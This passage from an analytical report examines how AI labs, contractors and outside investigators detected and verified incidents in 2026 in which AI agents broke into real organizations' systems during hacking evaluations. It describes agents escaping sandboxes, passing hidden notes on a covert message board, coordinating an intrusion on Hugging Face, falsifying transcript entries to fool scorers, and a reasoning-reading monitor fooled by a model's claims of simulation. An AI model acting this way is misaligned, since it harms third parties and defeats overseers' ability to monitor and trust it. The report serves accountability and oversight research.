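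Confidentiality is a more lasting obstacle. The logs describe a customer who did not ask to be part of an investigation, and a hosting company that discusses its customers with reporters will soon lose some of them. Reputation also affects what a company says, because even an intermediary with no stake in who the attacker was has a stake in whether its own product failed. Modal and JFrog both spoke publicly, and both mainly emphasized what reflected well on them: Modal its intact platform, and JFrog its fast repairs. Neither published logs that would let a reader trace the attack.

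### When nobody else has the records

OpenAI reports that agents read 956 secrets from its internal store on 19 July, and that the wider incident had no effect on customer data. No victim or intermediary outside the company has published anything that bears on either claim, though a cloud provider might hold some related logs. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behavior on OpenAI's premises, but they relied on OpenAI's records and did not supply separate ones. An outside reader can catch a bad interpretation of those records, but will struggle to notice a log that the company lost or never kept.

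A claim like that is testimony, but it can still be believable, particularly when it embarrasses the company making it. OpenAI gained little obvious advantage from admitting that its agents had reached so many of its own secrets. Its reassuring statement about customers deserves more caution, because OpenAI would want to make it whether or not its logs were complete.

Other claims might be checked against a second organisation's records, but none have been published. OpenAI says that on 26 May its agents used leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face, and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion. Hugging Face should have been able to check that against its own logs, but its published reconstruction starts on 9 July. OpenAI also says the agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when they reached the bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source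 project behind Google's browser. The tracker's operator may have logged the visit.

Hugging Face was lucky that a lab called about stolen credentials. No lab would have called if the intruder had been a private group running an open-weight model. Hugging Face would have had only an account name at Organization 1 and any server names the group had accidentally revealed, and it might still not know whose agents they were.

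## What labs find when they search their own records

The lab that ran an AI agent may have a complete transcript of an intrusion that the victim never noticed. In the summer of 2026, AI labs and one of their contractors searched such records and found break-ins they had not known about. A search can miss an intrusion because it covers the wrong records, or because the monitor fails to recognize an intrusion in the records it checks. Staff can also identify a problem without stopping it. OpenAI staff correctly diagnosed what agents in a test were doing two weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face, but let the test continue.

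### OpenAI's warnings before the attack

OpenAI says that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. Agents had built the board from files on OpenAI's Artifactory server.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to pass notes and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July.

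After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server with administrator rights. The responders took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day the agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board in early July and did not see why communication between agents mattered. The responders had identified the board a week earlier, but the finding apparently never reached those leaders. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that the company had cleared the board by 6 July. Both accounts can be true if staff wiped the board while rebuilding the server, without understanding what it was.

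OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. It learned of the intrusion about a week later, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is easy to misread on this point, because it said the company's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face, and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that attack played no part in the earlier one.

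OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the models often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI revised its monitoring in response to the incident, so the monitor should do well on this case. The company also doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

Paging staff earlier might not have changed much, given how they responded on 27 June. OpenAI now expects the staff it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and this new rule may help more.

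### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI told the story in stages over five weeks:

- **21 July:** OpenAI takes responsibility. It names one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions "an even more capable pre-release model". It says the models escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software, which it does not name.
- **28 and 29 July:** Updates identify the software as Artifactory and describe the unnamed model as a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They disclose the four accounts on other services, plus "a few accounts" that models entered during other evaluations.
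- **5 August:** Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI speak at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media (2026) reports that they revealed the message board and the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server. The agents had been working together for months, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, noted.
- **26 August:** The technical report describes the alert of 27 June and the decision not to stop the run, and lists timed events going back to 20 April.

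OpenAI labelled its first findings preliminary, and some of the later changes are normal for an investigation. But staff had known about the July takeover since 5 July, so OpenAI could have mentioned it without a long investigation. Anyone who read only the first post would have thought the trouble began with a single, unforeseen escape.

OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Forlini notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a lab can use as they are or rewrite, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked about the omission. The exact wording matters for the autonomy claim because it would show what limits the agents had. One agent's published reasoning suggests that the task covered only the assigned target, but this is a model's paraphrase from the middle of an attack and a poor substitute for the prompt.

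The August report also includes no code and quotes very little of what the agents wrote to each other, although OpenAI had shown examples at Black Hat. It quotes a short note from 12 May in which an agent asks for a missing file. Its other example, a message hidden in a web address, is hypothetical.

OpenAI does not say in its report which of the events it describes, if any, explain the "few accounts" in other evaluations. In September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. OpenAI had said in July that the agents used various public web tools but had not named the tools, so OpenAI and the researchers may both be right. A list of the tools would let their operators check their own logs.

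### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

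All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
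- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so nobody was likely to come across them by chance. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. If, to use made-up figures, the sample was 5% and the reviews detected half of the intrusions in it, each of the six runs would have had a 2.5% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one would have been about 14%.

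### Why the victims had not noticed

Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

A victim could easily have missed the intrusion. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Companies with systems on the internet see attempts of that kind all the time, so a victim would have had to pick out one success among many failures. Even then, it would have seen an unexplained login from a rented machine, with nothing to connect it to an AI lab.

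In the PyPI case, outsiders did detect the malware. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies scanning new packages for malware. Anthropic's accounts don't mention PyPI or any of these companies tracing the package to Claude. The uploader had registered with a disposable email address and posted malware, as a human criminal would have.

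Unlike victims, the lab can search transcripts that record the attack from the attacker's side, including the target's name and the model's reasons for choosing it. Once the lab has found an incident, the victim can check the lab's account against any logs it still has. Outsiders can't ask the victims to do this, because Anthropic has not named them.

The operator of a test environment may also be able to catch an intrusion by monitoring network traffic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, began a hacking evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute told OpenAI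 about this on 3 August.

### Irregular and its clients

Anthropic's three incidents all happened in tests from Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking evaluations for AI labs. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website. OpenAI made this public on 4 August.

Meta followed with its own disclosure on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes a statement blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access.

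The dates suggest that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of the other cases. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' wider activity because of Hugging Face, but it credits Irregular, not that review, with discovering this incident.

Meta's disclosure is harder to assess than the other two. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement, but doesn't mention a search of Meta's records or the number of runs involved. The best support for Meta's explanation is that two other labs had reported the same fault at the same contractor. Their reports make the misconfiguration believable, but don't show what the model did once it was online.

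OpenAI's model and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same website. In both cases, the name of a fictional target matched a real one, and an Irregular spokesperson told Martin that the three labs' incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Opus 4.7 also found user accounts in the real company's system that looked like leftovers from a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them, though those instances could have been Anthropic's other three runs. The website's owner could probably settle this by checking when each account appeared.

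Irregular is in the best position to know how many labs the fault affected. When Martin asked whether the publicly known companies were the only ones, Irregular's spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. Irregular did not respond when asked whether it was looking for more incidents.

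The statement "no current open issues" would be true once Irregular had closed the connection, no matter how many break-ins had already happened. Later that month, Anthropic found another in the same contractor's environment. Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, but it could publish the number of break-ins without naming anyone.

### What the first search missed

In its July search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

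The model had accidentally cut itself off from its assigned target. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. The discovery moved the earliest known incident back by three months and brought the total to seven runs. Staff made it because they were preparing records for outsiders. By then the intrusion was about seven months old, and the victim may no longer have had the logs to check it.

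Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". The Next Web called it a forensic exercise "on a scale almost no other developer could run".

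| Search | Records covered | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Millions of transcripts from training and evaluations | Cheating and probing of systems outside the task rose during training | How many other intrusions the transcripts contain |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 evaluation runs | Six runs in three incidents | Nothing about its main gap, which Anthropic found in August |
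| Anthropic, August | The set of transcripts missed in July | One more run, from January | Whether the victim's logs confirm it |
| Anthropic, by September | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents | What share of incidents the scan would catch |
| Irregular, from July | Its own test environment | Incidents at three labs, which those labs confirmed | Whether other clients were affected |

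### How many incidents a search misses

A monitor's recall is the share of real incidents it catches. On average, a search finds the true number of incidents multiplied by the share of relevant records it covers and by the monitor's recall. If a lab has 20 incidents in its records, searches 80% of those records and uses a monitor with 50% recall, it will find about eight.

Anthropic's July search did not cover all of its records, a gap that staff can find by listing what they searched. Low recall is harder to find because nothing marks the transcripts that the monitor has checked but failed to flag. The table shows how much recall matters for a lab that has searched all its records.

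| Recall | Likely true number if the search finds four | Chance of finding nothing if there are really four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0% |
| 80% | 5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 8 | 6% |
| 25% | 16 | 32% |
| 10% | 40 | 66% |

When a lab announces that it searched its records and found nothing, the public learns very little unless the lab also gives its monitor's recall, the share of actual intrusions the monitor detects.

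Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It would also have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it was doing. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed that incident, which the company considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When staff removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions.

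The monitor caught the research model only when it could see the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably work better. The result is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's new monitoring, which relies heavily on what agents write.

Uneven recall can also give a lab the wrong idea about why its models misbehave. Suppose a lab has 20 intrusions in its records. In ten of them the model writes that the target is real, and in the other ten it writes that everything is simulated. A monitor that catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second will find nine intrusions from the first and one from the second. The lab will miss half of its intrusions and wrongly conclude that its models nearly always recognize when a target is real.

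Anthropic gives no recall figure for the scan of 481 million transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that its recall is high. A scan that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 70% would do so about 24% of the time. These figures assume that the four are typical of the incidents in the records. Anthropic's staff had already studied them when they designed the scan, so it was probably better at finding these four than at finding unfamiliar ones.

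Intrusions are so rare that a lab trying to catch most of them has to read many false alarms. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read. A lab can reduce that number by making the monitor stricter about what it flags, but the monitor will then miss more real cases.

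Labs could measure a monitor's recall, the share of intrusions it finds, by planting realistic fake intrusions among their transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it found 80 of 100 planted cases, its recall would be about 80%, give or take eight points. Anthropic already builds simulated versions of its incidents to test its models, so it has much of the necessary material.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

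On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the test setup was more to blame than the models, which had been misinformed and believed they were attacking a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On 9 September, Anthropic went further and said it should not have been so confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own statements. By then it had run experiments on the transcripts. In one, staff showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

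Staff also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. It gave up its original route to uploading the package only when staff added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. These replays are strong evidence against the July explanation, because if a false belief had been driving the model's behavior, weakening that belief should have changed the behavior.

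In July, Anthropic said one reason for "cautious optimism" was that the research model had stopped after recognizing a real company. But when staff replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky, though it notes that a model with many chances to stop might still do so eventually.

Some of the published details changed too. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. The September assessment adds that the model deleted a user account in one run. A day after publishing the assessment, Anthropic corrected two more details. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had broken into one neighboring system, not several. PyPI's records should show when the package appeared and disappeared,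 so its time online is one of the few details that someone outside Anthropic could confirm.

In July, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week, and the September assessment announced its publication. Readers can now see the model's reasoning in context and judge whether it had good reason to think it was in a simulation. The transcript covers only one of seven runs, and Anthropic chose which one. But it comes from the incident that worries Anthropic most, so the company probably didn't pick it to look good. The replays are harder for outsiders to check because doing so requires access to the model as well as the transcript.

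### The milder cases

"Of similar or worse severity" left room for other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
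- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's own web tool

Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a local police department, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Only some of these actions are intrusions. Running commands on someone else's server clearly is one, and getting around a token may be, but submitting a form that anyone can submit is not, even if the result is unwelcome. A count of "AI incidents" that combines all three would be hard to interpret.

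The October cases also show that what a lab discloses depends on its threshold for reporting. OpenAI set a high one on 28 July, when it said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. That statement remained true after Irregular told OpenAI about the exploited website the next day, because a break-in at one small site is far below that level. Labs could avoid leaving out such cases by reporting how many they found at each level of severity, including those they consider minor.

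*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The agencies can therefore check Anthropic's account against their own logs, but a journalist who wants to check it doesn't know which agencies to ask.

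## What outside investigators could and could not check

A lab can make its account easier to believe by letting outsiders read the records behind it. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

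The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same tests. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so the investigation shows little about the others.

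### What changed in the public account

The biggest change was to the account of the agents' motive. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still described their goal as stealing test solutions, as both companies had. The transcripts suggested that their goal was instead to get their own answers past the scorer. The agents could produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board, and they aimed to learn from records of other test runs on Hugging Face how to get them accepted.

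The investigators had an AI model tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It tagged 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When asked to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The earlier explanation was therefore partly right. The percentages are rough, because the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents had also joined an attack that was already under way, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. The better evidence for the new explanation is that the agents kept going when they already had answers.

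The investigators could also see the agents' instructions, which OpenAI has not published. By their account, each agent was told to use only one specified flaw in its assigned target and warned that any other approach would fail the test. This weakens Hannes Cools's objection that the AI had followed its prompt.

The agents later took orders from each other. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed the orders, but the agreement with OpenAI did not allow the investigators to study the training. No agent warned a human, though a search of all the transcripts found that between three and six had briefly considered it.

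Some of the findings help explain Hugging Face's records, such as the drop in activity on 10 July. According to the transcripts, agents spent that day trying leaked credentials and asking for access to private datasets. They first got files out of a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 the next morning.

Activity at Hugging Face roughly halved on 12 July. At about 01:30 that day, a large group of agents stopped running at the same moment, and by early morning all the main coordinators had stopped. The investigators think something outside the agents ended these runs, but they don't know what. OpenAI could probably find out from its records of the test jobs. The attack was already declining when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The remaining agents' transcripts show that their credentials stopped working that day, which supports Hugging Face's account of when it shut them out.

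### Testing for missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected. It later supplied about 200 more. The investigators proposed a much broader set, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the transcripts already supplied because collecting the rest would have taken much longer.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find each message's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author for only three of those. A later search by OpenAI raised this to six.

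Because the sample is so small, three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and identified who wrote 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and it invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. The investigators discovered the falsified transcript entries only on their third visit, so they would have missed them if they had published after the second.

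They then ran the test again on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. In their appendix, Wijk and colleagues report tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to an agent but not to an action. They could not trace the last one at all. (The appendix's table adds up to 101, so the investigators probably counted one message twice, but this hardly affects the result.)

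What can a sample of 100 prove? Suppose that agents missing from the dataset wrote a share *p* of all the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at most one of their messages is

(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99

The probability of finding at most one untraceable message falls to 5% when *p*, the share of messages that are untraceable, is about 4.7%. A larger share would probably have produced more than one. The same method gives a limit for the seven messages that the investigators could not match to a recorded action.

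| What may be missing | In the sample | Best estimate | Upper limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages by agents with no transcript in the dataset | 1 of 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| Messages with no matching action in any transcript | 7 of 100 | 7% | 12.7% |

The investigators concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair reading of the best estimate, but the sample alone supports only "at least about 95%". The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so agents missing from the dataset could have written nearly 3,000 of them.

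Even that limit depends on the matches being correct. An AI agent did the tracing, and its instructions to try again creatively when it failed could have led it to report false matches. The investigators could have measured this by hiding some transcripts and counting how often the agent still claimed to have found the author.

The sample also can't reveal an attacking agent that never posted on the board. OpenAI selected most of the final transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so such an agent could be missing from the transcripts too. The roughly 285 earlier transcripts reduce this risk, because OpenAI chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion itself.

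The test could also easily have missed rare but important activity. If one message in 1,000 came from an unknown group of agents, a sample of 100 would include such a message only about 10% of the time. The test is still good evidence that the investigators saw most of what happened on the board.

### Falsified entries

Agents had falsified small entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. A transcript alone therefore can't prove what an agent did, and investigators should check important actions against records the agent could not alter.

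All the falsified entries the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. They were meant to fool the scorer, not people, and a search for agents faking their written reasoning found none. But 7% is probably an underestimate, because an earlier search for deception missed the falsified entries completely and the later one missed at least one case the investigators knew about. Subtler changes would have been harder to find.

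The message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it, so they could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and all the observed attempts had failed. But the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check the day when tampering would have been easiest.

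Hugging Face's logs would be a good check on the transcripts, because an agent could not change those logs by falsifying its own transcript. To match the logs to the transcripts, investigators need to know when each action happened. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators estimated the times in between from points where an agent had seen the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though a few were off by hours.

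That is usually accurate enough to match an agent's command to an entry in Hugging Face's logs. Wijk and colleagues don't describe making such a comparison. They relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own timelines for some technical details of the attack.

### AI models as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

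GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them, though they didn't catch it doing so. They also found ordinary mistakes, such as one analysis agent leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change that an agent had proposed to a private Hugging Face repository, but didn't make clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behavior was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Anthropic's monitor had made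 a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's belief that everything was a simulation.

Mistakes are hardest to catch when the model misses something, as in Hugging Face's own analysis. The report's quotations, which a person can look up, are therefore stronger evidence than its statements about what the searches did not find.

It would have helped to have a second model from another developer review at least a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI might not want to send them to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own servers, as Hugging Face had done with GLM-5.2. The two models might still miss some of the same things, but they would be less likely to make all the same mistakes.

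### What the agreement left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that led to the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the earlier board. Agents were already helping each other in that transcript, so the investigators could explain how the July board began but not how agents first came to cooperate.

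The two sides also agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI, which did not design the test, had asked for the last question. It was reasonable to ask, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the required way, which gives agents a reason to cheat. The answer also puts some of the blame on the test.

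The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, and whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. Because of the last exclusion, a reader who wants to know whether there were other victims has to rely on OpenAI or wait for a victim to come forward.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could ask for more data and sometimes got it. They had only OpenAI's word for several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody could therefore test whether the model would do the same thing again, though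 deactivating and encrypting it may have been a sensible precaution.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published report, which paraphrases others and marks the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model had been trained and used. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

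### What METR had asked for

METR had proposed a much deeper kind of investigation on 28 July (the date given in its *Updates*), the day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst ones. A METR report published in May had already documented 44 incidents.

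| METR's proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | Investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the board's activity over one week |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
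| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had said that first investigations could be narrower to give the public basic facts sooner, and the investigation at OpenAI fits that description. It provided much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. OpenAI now says it has fixed many of the problems, but no published outside investigation has tested whether the fixes address the cause.

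### Was the investigation independent?

Critics have argued that the report shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could remove text, and METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some critics think METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't see the transcripts of the first agents to cooperate. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity for an independent investigation without facing the scrutiny of one.

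METR says it needs good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from sharing bad news voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of this risk and that it affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they stand by their conclusions.

That admission supports the critics more than OpenAI's right to redact does. The authors could tell readers when OpenAI had removed something important, but readers can't see where an author softened the wording to protect future access. The free computing is a weaker objection, because METR can find money elsewhere but can get OpenAI's transcripts only from OpenAI. The computing was used to analyze OpenAI's own data, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

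However, the report includes facts that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, such as how little of the activity its earlier selection of transcripts had covered. OpenAI also kept working with both organizations. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. This supports METR's argument that cooperation produces useful criticism, although it doesn't show what either organization has held back to keep working with OpenAI.

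METR was probably right to accept the terms. If it had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's logs, and the logs could not have shown how many agents were involved or why they acted. But the researchers' analysis was more independent than the investigation as a whole, because OpenAI decided which events they could investigate. Any outsider without a legal right to the records would have faced much the same choice.

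### CrowdStrike

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike is better equipped to examine servers and network logs than the three AI researchers who carried out the METR and Redwood investigation. It could, for example, check OpenAI's statement that the incident had no effect on customer data, which was outside that investigation's scope.

However, CrowdStrike is assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and in the United States a company that expects a lawsuit can often keep such work confidential. To judge how much CrowdStrike's involvement adds, readers would need to know which findings it tested, which records it used, and whether it disagreed with anything. OpenAI could publish a list of those findings without releasing the records.

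### METR's work at Anthropic

METR also plans to review Anthropic's break-ins, and Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for that review. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes no report on these incidents. But the list also leaves out the August report on Hugging Face, so METR may have published a report on them without listing it.

METR's other recent work on Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or block it entirely. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, when a company can block publication, the public may never learn about the reviews it blocks, and no single review can solve that problem.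 Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the removed evidence, but they know how much of the argument depends on it.

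These terms also allowed METR to disagree publicly, even though Anthropic could redact non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The review of the break-ins could be more thorough than the one at OpenAI because Anthropic found just seven runs, few enough for people to read the transcripts in full instead of relying on an AI model's summaries. Anthropic has already rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with the same model, so METR may be able to design its own reruns. If Anthropic also gave METR the victims' names in confidence, METR could ask the victims for their logs and compare them with the transcripts.

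## Reports of outside hackers using AI, and claims that failed when checked

When an outside hacker uses a commercial AI model, often only the lab that provides the model can see what the AI did in the attack. The hacker has no reason to report it, and the victim usually can't tell which model was involved, as Hugging Face couldn't in July.

### What a lab can see of its customers

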